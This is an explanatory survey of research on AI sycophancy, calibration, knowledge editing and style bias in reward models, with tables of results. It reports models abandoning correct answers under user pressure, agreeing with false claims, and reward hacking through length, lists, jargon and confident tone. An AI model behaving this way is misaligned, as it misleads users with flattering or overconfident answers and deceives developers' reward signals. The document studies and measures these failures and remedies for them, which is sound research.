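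| Model | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers repaired with a reference note | Wrong answers repaired with the note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The two Llama models gave up right answers under pressure alone more often than they accepted good evidence. All four models also responded less to the same note when it came from the user. Results varied widely around these averages. Gemma lost 96.4% of its right answers on a fact-checking dataset but only 20.0% on mathematical word problems.

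These are small open models, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven larger commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each conversation was replayed with and without the user's pushback, because models change some answers when simply asked again. Most of the results concern 240 short moral scenarios with no agreed right answer, so those results measure how easily a model changes its verdict, not whether the change is an improvement.

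How often a model yielded to a stated opinion was generally unrelated to how often it yielded to a challenge. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the replay without pushback when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of −0.01, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading.

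The models' verdicts also shifted much more on scenarios where their own repeated answers disagreed. The opposing opinion shifted Claude Sonnet 5's verdict by 25.5 points on average but by 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where its answers were most divided. Bayes' rule predicts some of this, since the same evidence is more likely to change an uncertain answer. But the opinion also shifted Sonnet 5's verdict by 17.5 points on scenarios where its repeated answers had all agreed.

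Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. One model reworked the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any work. Simply counting changed answers would make both look equally sycophantic.

### Comparing the change in confidence with Bayes' rule

A model can also become far too confident in a user's claim without changing its answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures this by asking a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely the evidence would be otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should assign to the outcome once it has the evidence, and the researchers compare this with the probability the model actually states. The comparison checks whether the model's estimates are consistent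 with each other. It doesn't require a known right answer, so it works for moral judgments as well as forecasts.

To isolate the user's influence, they ask for the final probability in three versions. The first includes no opinion, the second says that a named person expects the outcome, and the third says that the user does. Their measure of the user's additional influence is the difference in log-odds between the last two:

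log [p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log [p(other person) / (1 − p(other person))]

All six models in the main comparison moved further towards the user than towards the other person. The difference ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. These differences would raise a probability of 50% to about 52% and 76% respectively.

The second measure is the typical distance between the model's stated probability and the one Bayes' rule gives. The models' error already averaged about 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the user expressed an opinion. The opinion's effect depended on the direction of the existing error. It increased Claude Haiku 4.5's error by 0.032 when the model had moved too far towards the outcome, and reduced it by 0.091 when the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues regard the improvement as accidental, because pressure from the user happened to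 offset a different mistake.

Neither measure fully captures how much a user's view should count. The Bayesian target leaves out the user's opinion, so it gives that opinion no value as evidence. Comparing the user with another person is fairer, but it assumes that the user knows no more than the other person, which is false when the subject is the user's own meetings.

### How preference training distorts confidence

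Sharma and colleagues suspected that assistants learn to agree with users because of the human preferences used to train them. They examined 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful response. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from these labels.

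A model that used features of two responses to predict which one people would choose was correct on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

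Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets on both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result, and the differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

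The pattern was less reassuring when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, while Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, so the source of the preferences and the instructions people receive seem to matter. Even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement is rewarded, and the model might then agree with false claims too.

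Training can amplify a weak preference for agreement. This is one possible explanation for the behaviour of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it was too agreeable. Suppose an assistant initially answers "12 March" 70% of the time and "13 March" 30% of the time, and the user prefers 13 March. If the reward model gives one extra point for agreeing with the user, training with a KL penalty of strength β = 1 can raise the probability of "13 March" to about 54%, making it the more likely answer even though the correct date has not changed.

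Tone can distort stated confidence in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward model compresses many human values into one uncalibrated score, and how training can raise that score through features such as an authoritative tone. If people prefer "The meeting is on 12 March" to "The meeting is probably on 12 March", the assistant may learn to drop the "probably" regardless of the evidence.

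### Repairing confidence after training and through the reward

Temperature scaling is a simple fix that leaves the weights unchanged. It divides the model's raw scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities, and a T above 1 makes the model less certain. With two possible dates and T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. Developers choose T by comparing confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers.

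Scaling can't restore a right answer that the model has already abandoned, because it keeps the answers in the same order. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested three temperatures in 42 combinations of model and dataset, and the revised answer never changed. But scaling can affect whether the assistant keeps its answer if software corrects the confidence before weighing the objection. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time in such cases. The objection lowers the corrected 75% to 46%, so the assistant should switch, whereas starting from 90% would have led it to keep its answer.

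This works only if the assistant's initial confidence is informative. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, initial confidence predicted harmful changes only weakly, with a median score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' explanations were no more reliable. When models abandoned right answers without pressure from a named speaker, 95% of their explanations gave reasons about the subject, which the researchers classed as after-the-fact justification.

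Atwell and colleagues tested a related repair on their Bayesian measures. They first corrected the models' initial probabilities to match known outcomes, then adjusted the odds after the evidence by the same factor. Correcting only the initial probabilities made the models less consistent with Bayes' rule, while correcting both made them more consistent. The user's extra influence barely changed, falling from 0.624 to 0.613 for Llama 3.2 3B. This is expected because the same factor applies to the user's opinion and the other person's, and cancels in the difference between their log-odds.

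Developers can also change the reward so that a model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. When the model states a confidence of c, they can set the penalty at (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. For an answer with a 72% chance of being right, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.20, when the model states 72%. If it states 100%, the average penalty rises to 0.28. This method requires questions whose answers the developer can check.

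Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They had a language model write up to 32 reviews of each of 300 poems and selected the review with the highest reward. With the original reward, choosing from more reviews made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem, but with the penalty it depended less on the user's opinion. The study didn't test factual corrections, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would also make a model reject true ones.

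A third approach trains the model to follow Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, using the same targets whether or not the question included an opinion. This reduced the user's extra influence from 1.16 to 0.12. But it also raised the other person's influence from about zero to 0.66, so the model had partly learned to treat everyone's opinion as it had treated the user's. Training it to prefer the more consistent of two estimates had smaller effects on both, reducing the user's extra influence to 0.41 and raising the other person's influence to 0.29.

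### Training on conversations with planted errors

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a mistake enters a conversation and nobody corrects it. In some tests the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the researchers inserted one as if the assistant had given it earlier, sometimes repeatedly. They tested ten models on tasks including mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions.

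A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy on 43 spatial reasoning problems from 45.6% to 17.9% for GPT-4.1, from 84.6% to 68.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 64.9% to 41.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an average loss of 39% of the original accuracy. Planting the error in the assistant's earlier replies caused an average loss of 37%, although Sonnet 4.6 lost only about 5 percentage points.

Repeated errors lowered scores further. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 58.0% on six benchmarks without planted errors, 48.1% after one wrong reply and 37.8% after five. A single wrong suggestion from the user lowered its average even more, to 28.2%. The models' answers also became more uniform after they saw an error, so a method that treats consistent answers as a sign of confidence would rate the models as more certain.

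Nam and colleagues argue that competence offers little protection, because a model's accuracy on a problem without an error was only weakly related to its accuracy on the same problem with one. This was true of many of the small models. But when the user's suggestion was wrong, the correlation was 0.74 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so those models tended to keep answers they could reliably find.

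To address this, the researchers planted errors in training conversations and used reinforcement learning to reward right answers. They trained three small models this way and compared them with the same models trained without planted errors. Averaged across models and tasks, accuracy was 60% higher in relative terms when users made mistakes, and 43% higher when earlier replies contained mistakes. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after a wrong suggestion from the user.

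| Model and type of question | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, logical | 29.0 | 29.9 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, social | 13.4 | 22.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, logical | 31.8 | 12.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, social | 24.7 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, logical | 62.0 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, social | 38.0 | 40.4 | 61.0 |

The gains were large in five of the six cases, and many carried over to benchmarks not used for training. But Qwen3 4B did not improve on logical questions, and Qwen2.5 3B's gain there looks larger because ordinary training had made that model worse.

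The models may also have learned a shortcut: since the planted answers were wrong, a model could improve its chances on a multiple-choice question by ruling out whatever answer the conversation contained. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, Gemma 2 2B scored 13.6% before training, without planted errors. After training, it scored 33.8% with three planted errors, about what guessing among the other three options would give. But its original score was below chance, so it may only have learned to answer in the right format. Nam and colleagues did not test for the shortcut by suggesting right answers to the trained models and seeing whether they accepted them.

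### Whether resistance also blocks true corrections

Ma and colleagues did run such a check on their own training methods. They used Direct Preference Optimization to train some models to keep right answers under pressure, others to accept good evidence, and a third group to do both. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, show how much the outcome depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Resistance only: right answers lost / wrong answers repaired | Both kinds: right answers lost / wrong answers repaired |
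|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 / +0.1 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | −32.9 / −53.7 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematical word problems) | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

On the fact-checking dataset, training for resistance alone prevented many harmful changes but also prevented a larger number of useful ones. On PopQA, the same training reduced harmful changes and increased useful ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. In the three models other than Qwen3, resistance training reduced yielding to pressure in all 12 combinations of model and dataset but impaired the response to evidence in 9 of them. It didn't reduce yielding in Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well.

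Training for both goals helped, but it failed to improve both on 7 of the 16 combinations. With Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, it reduced useful changes on the fact-checking dataset by 24.3 points. Training only on good evidence made Llama 3.1 8B 15.0 points more likely to accept a correct reference note on the mathematical problems, but also 11.7 points more likely to yield to unsupported pressure.

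Editing a trained model directly can have a similar effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested pruning, which removes selected parts of a model, as a way to reduce sycophancy. In nearly every condition, the pruned models made fewer harmful changes but also fewer useful ones.

Ma and colleagues found a possible reason inside the models. Many of the components that contributed to yielding under pressure also contributed to accepting evidence, so suppressing one behaviour could easily suppress the other. They tried to separate the two by adjusting the models' internal activity only in ways specific to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, this made the models modestly more selective, though the gains varied by model.

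## Overfitting when one correction is written into the weights

A calendar entry is enough to preserve a corrected meeting date. Other corrections concern facts that matter to every user, such as the name of a company's new chief executive, and retraining a whole model for each one would be expensive. Knowledge editing is a family of methods that change a small part of a model's weights to alter one statement the model makes.

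Researchers describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. For example, an edit might make a model name Steve Jobs instead of Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft. Tests often use false answers like this one because the model is unlikely to have learned them before the edit.

After the edit, the model must name Steve Jobs when a user asks who founded Microsoft. The edit should also extend to paraphrases ("Who established Microsoft?") and to consequences, such as which university the founder attended. Unrelated answers should stay the same, including other facts about Microsoft. A method can easily meet one of these requirements by failing another. For example, a model that answers "Steve Jobs" to every question handles every paraphrase but gets unrelated questions wrong.

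### From one statement to a change in weights

Much of the research concerns locate-then-edit methods, which choose a place in the model and then change the weights there. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) explains the procedure with an edit that makes the model name Singapore as the capital of Malaysia.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, a list of numbers that the model keeps for every word or piece of a word. One part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. Its first matrix of weights produces a key, and its second matrix turns that key into a value that carries information about the subject. To choose which layer to edit, developers copy internal states from one run of the model into another and measure the effect on the answer, or they try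 every layer. The edit changes the second matrix, using the key the model produces at the end of the subject's name, here "Malaysia".

The software next looks for a value that would make the model answer "Singapore". It starts with the current value and adjusts it in small steps, without changing any weights yet. The adjustments minimise the average of −log P("Singapore") over prompts that put various random texts in front of "The capital of Malaysia is", so that the result doesn't depend on a single sentence.

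Finally, the software solves for a new matrix Ŵ that produces this value while changing other outputs of the old matrix W as little as possible. It minimises

λ Σ ‖Ŵk₀ − Wk₀‖² + Σ ‖Ŵkₑ − vₑ‖²

The keys k₀ stand for information to preserve, kₑ is the key for the edited fact, and vₑ is the new value. A larger λ protects existing information more. A formula gives the updated matrix directly, so this step needs no gradual training. If the matrix were a single weight, the edit required it to rise by 2, and both terms counted equally, the formula would raise it by 1. A real matrix has many dimensions, so it can often satisfy both terms better than this, unless the keys are similar.

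ROME, an early method, requires the edited key to produce the new value exactly. Its successor, MEMIT, uses the compromise above and can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions that should not affect preserved facts.

### The edited answer in the wrong places

These methods tend to make the new answer too probable. Gupta and colleagues found that three unedited models assigned facts from their original training an average probability of 39% to 52%. After an edit, the new answer's average probability was between 65% and 99%, depending on the method and model. High confidence in a true correction is harmless in itself but becomes a problem if the new answer also appears in reply to other questions.

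In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, EVOKE, to test for this. Its questions mention or imply the edited subject or relation but have a right answer other than the edited one. The table shows the percentage of questions for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the right answer a higher probability than the edited one.

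| Type of question | Example after the Microsoft edit | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 94.2 | 34.9 | 50.5 |
| Same subject | In what year did Microsoft start? | 80.4 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| Same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 84.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| Same relation, after a reminder | The founder of Microsoft is Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 64.8 | 32.6 | 39.3 |

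On questions about the consequences of an edit, ROME raised the average probability of the edited answer from 0.27% to 41%, even though that answer was wrong for these questions. For example, "Steve Jobs" can't be the answer to a question that asks for a university. ROME also raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 18%, so the edited model did make some use of the new fact.

A model that ignored the edit would score well on this measure, as the unedited model does, so the scores are meaningful only for edits that worked. ROME and MEMIT meet this condition because they made the new answer more probable than the old one on at least 95% of paraphrased questions.

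ROME and MEMIT change what the model associates with the subject, which probably explains why answers about Microsoft degrade more than answers about Amazon. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the new statement, also ties the answer to the relation. Fine-tuning raised the edited answer's average probability on same-relation questions from 0.3% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues trace both problems to the training objective, which rewards one answer to one prompt and does not specify where that answer stops applying.

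A single edit is enough to cause overfitting. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the editing method ROME on GPT-J with 1,683 factual statements, one edit at a time. A common way to check for side effects is to question the model about similar subjects, such as the Louvre after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. That check alone would have missed most of the damage. Its score fell only from 82.4% to 79.5%, while the score on questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as the tower's colour, fell from 79.7% to 11.9%.

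The study links the failure to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words to predict the next one. After an edit, parts of this mechanism gave too much weight to the edited subject. When the researchers restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54% on one kind of test question and by 90% on another. They then added a penalty during editing to keep the affected attention weights close to their original values. Scores on the two main tests of side effects improved by up to 131% and 296% in relative terms, while edit success fell by 0.19%.

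### How damage builds up over many edits

A developer who edits facts for many users will change the same few matrices repeatedly. Each change can disturb earlier edits and what the model learned in its original training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to earlier work that Gupta and colleagues cite, ROME and MEMIT ruin a model's general abilities within a few hundred successive edits, while AlphaEdit lasts for about 3,000.

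Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the new answer was still more probable than the old one for only 49.7% of the edits.

The growth of the edited matrices is part of the explanation. By the end, their overall size had about doubled with AlphaEdit and increased more than tenfold with MEMIT. Larger weights produce larger outputs, and the final hidden state is the sum of all layers' outputs. If two outputs of equal length are at right angles, their sum points halfway between them, but if one becomes ten times longer, the sum points within 6 degrees of it. In Llama 3 8B, one edited layer initially supplied about 1% of the total length of all outputs. After 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the edited layers then drown out information that other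 tasks need.

### Limiting the change

Gupta and colleagues reduce excessive confidence by stopping the optimisation earlier. The search for a new value normally continues after the model has begun to give the new answer, because −log P keeps falling as P approaches 1. They stop as soon as the new answer is the most probable one after every random text. With a batch version of ROME, this lowered the probability of edited facts in Llama 3 8B from 99% to 61%. Stopping early also made editing 39% to 76% faster. With AlphaEdit on the same model, it increased the share of edits that still held after 10,000 had been made from 72.7% to 88.4%.

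To limit growth, they add a penalty on the distance between the new matrix and the original. In the single-weight example, a penalty that counts twice as much as either of the other terms would cut the increase from 1 to 0.5. This is similar to shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a typical value.

Adding the two measures to MEMIT raised the share of edits that held in Llama 3 8B from 49.7% to 88.8%, and the score on paraphrases from 49.3% to 78.2%. The model kept its performance on six general language tests. But the score for neighbouring facts that the edits did not target reached only 60.1%, up from 51.3%. On the older GPT2-XL, the average of the three editing scores hardly changed.

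Zhang and colleagues had less success with general remedies, although they were studying a different problem, the scope of individual edits. A tight limit on fine-tuning reduced overfitting in GPT-J, but the model then ranked the new answer above the old one on only 45% of paraphrases, compared with 98% without the limit. Editing many facts together made little difference, since each fact still came with very few examples. Adding paraphrases of the new fact made overfitting worse, presumably because they taught the model to give the same answer to more kinds of sentence. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, did help. These facts show the model where the new answer doesn't belong.

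Their own method, Learn the Inference, builds on the observation that an unedited model can often use a new fact sensibly if the fact is in its prompt. The method gives the unedited model the new fact followed by the question, and records the model's internal representation of the subject and its output probabilities. It then looks for an edit that reproduces both without the fact in the prompt, while still making the new answer probable. HypReflect's training uses a similar idea.

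With this addition, ROME's score in GPT-J rose from 34.9% to 69.8% on consequences and from 6.8% to 28.4% on other questions about the same subject. The paraphrase score fell slightly, from 99.3% to 96.3%. The unedited model scored 80.4% on the same-subject questions, so the edit still spoiled most of the answers it had gotten right.

### Keeping the correction outside the weights

Another option is to leave the weights alone and intervene only when a question concerns the correction. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, do this by changing the hidden state while the model answers. For each fact, they generate 512 pairs of sentences that differ in one name, for example one that links the Apple A5 chip to Apple and one that links it to Google. From the model's hidden states for these pairs, the software computes a direction r that represents the change from one fact to the other.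 It then applies

h' = h + α · sign(h · r) · r

where h is the current hidden state and α sets the size of the shift. A separate classifier first judges whether the question is relevant to the edit, and if not, h stays as it is.

GRACE, an older method, saves a key for each correction in an external store and substitutes a stored value when the model's internal state is close enough to that key. MEND trains a second network to turn a correction into a weight change. Zhong and colleagues tested all of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with the following results in percent.

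| Method | Edit holds | Paraphrases | Consequences | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 99.8 | 38.4 | 0.5 |
| MEND | 97.6 | 59.5 | 45.4 | 98.2 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 52.3 | 27.6 | 94.7 |
| GRACE | 100 | 1.0 | 18.2 | 100 |
| REACT | 95.6 | 82.2 | 49.7 | 100 |

MEMIT's paraphrase score is much lower here than in EVOKE because the new answer had to be the model's first choice, whereas in EVOKE it only had to be more probable than the old one. Fine-tuning caused extensive forgetting, changing nearly every unrelated answer after at most 25 training steps on three layers.

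GRACE has the opposite weakness. It reproduced every correction and changed nothing else, but it almost never applied one to a paraphrased question. A looser rule for matching keys would presumably catch more paraphrases but might also match unrelated questions. Storing corrections outside the model therefore protects it from damage but doesn't determine how broadly they should apply.

REACT has the best balance in this table. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, it made the right answer more probable than the edited one 98% of the time, compared with 21% for MEMIT. But it gave those right answers an average probability of 30%, while GRACE, which rarely intervenes, gave them 56%. Zhong and colleagues describe REACT's moderate probabilities as deliberate caution, but for questions outside the edit they look more like a side effect. Training REACT also took about 52 hours of processor time per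 model, and Zhong and colleagues expect that the best results on a new dataset would require further training.

A simpler way to store a correction is to keep it as text and add it to the prompt, as assistants with memory do, but this also has side effects. In the EVOKE table, putting the Microsoft statement before a question about another company lowered the unedited GPT-J's score from 84.3% to 64.8%. Llama 3.1 8B with GRACE showed a similar drop, from 88.8% to 69.2%. All of these models are small, and larger ones may be less affected.

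### One problem that improved answers to many others

Training on a single example sometimes generalises very well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

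The training used a stored final answer but no worked solution. In each step, the software made 128 copies of the problem and the model wrote eight solutions to each. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored one and 0 otherwise. Training then made solutions with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If six of the eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.75, so training raises the probability of each right solution modestly and lowers that of each wrong one more strongly. If all eight are right, the reward causes no change.

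Training on an edit keeps pushing the probability of one fixed text towards 1. With a checkable reward, the model writes its own solutions, which vary, so training strengthens what the successful ones have in common, such as setting up the equation correctly or stating the answer in the required form. Much of that is useful for other problems.

The model eventually overfit. One of the training problems was about wind pressure on a sail, and the model solved it nearly every time within 100 steps. After about 1,400 steps, its solutions to that problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish. Its solutions to other problems were still readable, and its MATH500 score was still 74%. Gains beyond the first 150 steps depended largely on an extra training term that encourages varied output.

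That term also explains why training on an answer the model never guessed could still raise its score. Used alone, without any reward for right answers, the term raised the MATH500 score to 63.4% in 20 steps. The stored answer to the wind problem was slightly wrong, 12.8 instead of 12.7, but correcting it made little difference. A plausible wrong correction did more harm than one the model couldn't learn. When the stored answer was replaced with 4, which the model could learn to produce, the best score was only 57.0%, compared with 64.4% for an absurdly large number that it never guessed.

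These results suggest that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Before training, it answered 12.7 to the wind problem in 57.8% of attempts. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain from training on some problems, and on the full set, may come from fixing the format of answers. The benefit was much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B, whose MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 45.8%.

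Later work disputes what the gains mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 but not Llama 3.1 8B. It attributes most of the apparent improvement to the model adapting to the prompt format and recalling problems from its original training data. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found signs of memorisation. Given 60% of a MATH500 problem, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

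But Wu and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as random rewards work where a model can already find the right answer if it gets several attempts, and they don't think memorisation is the main cause. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% on logic puzzles that showed no sign of having been in its training data. On other logic tasks, where the model usually couldn't find the right answer even with several attempts, random rewards often lowered scores, while correct rewards still helped. They reach a similar conclusion about training on one example, which generally helps with the task the example comes from but improves other tasks mainly where the model is already strong. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) nevertheless reports that training on a carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

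One-example reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for knowledge editing. If a model never names a company's new chief executive, it is never rewarded for the right name and can't learn it this way. The method works better for corrections to code. If a user reports that a function fails on an empty list, the developer can turn the report into an automatic test, and the model can learn from many different programs that pass it.

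## How style distorts preference judgements and reward models

Automatic tests can check code, but they can't measure whether an email reads well or a piece of advice is useful. For most writing, developers instead rely on reward models trained on people's choices between two answers. Those choices depend partly on length, layout and tone, so the reward model learns to score answers on these features as well as on quality.

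### How a longer wrong answer can win

Suppose an assistant writes two drafts to confirm a client meeting on 12 March. The first gives the right date in 40 words. The second gives 13 March in 190 words, with a bulleted agenda and a confident tone. Raters can easily see the agenda, but they have to open the calendar to find the mistake. If they check the calendar in one comparison out of five and then choose the correct draft, but otherwise choose the longer draft 65% of the time, the wrong draft wins 52% of comparisons.

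User edits can introduce the same bias, since a hurried user may fix the greeting and overlook a wrong date.

The reward model sees the drafts but not the calendar, so length is a much easier cue to learn than accuracy. A simple description of the result splits the score into two parts:

score = quality + b × length

Suppose b adds one point per 100 words, and the right draft has a quality of 2 and the wrong one a quality of 1. The right draft, which is shorter, then scores 2.4, and the wrong one scores 2.9. Reward models usually turn scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an answer a probability of σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) of beating another, where d is its score minus the other's. The wrong draft leads by half a point, so it has a 62% chance of winning. If both drafts had the same length, its chance would be 27%.

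Training makes this worse because the policy can write longer answers than any the raters saw, and adding words is easier than improving quality. A 400-word draft with the same wrong date would score 5 and beat the short draft 93% of the time.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that answers grew longer in this way when they trained assistants on the scores of existing reward models. With one reward model, the average answer from Gemma 2 9B grew from 1,521 to 2,365 characters, while its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.7 to 55.3. The learning rate may explain some of that fall, but correcting the reward for length made the fall smaller under the same settings. The paper also cites evidence that a reward based on length alone can reproduce most of the improvement from training with ordinary reward models.

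### What human raters notice and overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone and accuracy separately. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and crowd workers marked the factual errors. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more.

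In a separate test on 900 answers, one group of workers rated overall quality and another marked specific faults. A factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Workers also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which would fit with errors being harder to check. When the researchers showed an answer next to the wrong question, workers judged it less factual, even though the mismatch doesn't affect whether its claims are true. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

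Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't prove bias by itself, because better answers might deserve a more confident tone. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is stronger evidence of bias. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* also found that evaluators, who included crowd workers, experts and language models, were too lenient towards factual errors when comparing deliberately flawed answers.

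Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 pairs of chatbot answers and had some participants read them while others heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the estimated effect of length was 4.92 points for readers and 3.52 for listeners, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The longer answers may have been better, but that can't explain the difference between the groups, since both received the same words.

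Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 pairs, about as often as they would by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, since a single reader's ratings had a reliability of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, while the average of about nine readers reached 0.74. The study shows that presentation affects ratings, but not how often presentation hides a mistake, because it did not vary accuracy.

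Adding raters reduces noise but does not remove a bias they share. If nine independent raters each have a 62% chance of choosing the wrong draft, a majority of them will choose it about 77% of the time.

### How reward models and model judges exaggerate these preferences

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether models depend on style more than people do. They created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, prevents side effects of the rewriting from deciding the result.

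Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a majority of three raters is noisy, but noise doesn't explain why the models' errors tended to favour the added feature. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference.

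The training data contained a weaker form of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used lists, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons, such as more expert knowledge. A reward model that can't identify those reasons may learn to reward the jargon itself.

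Lists are an exception. The reward models in the study preferred the version with lists up to 89.5% of the time, but people in the experiment preferred it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only 12.6% of these pairs. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show that a reward model is wrong.

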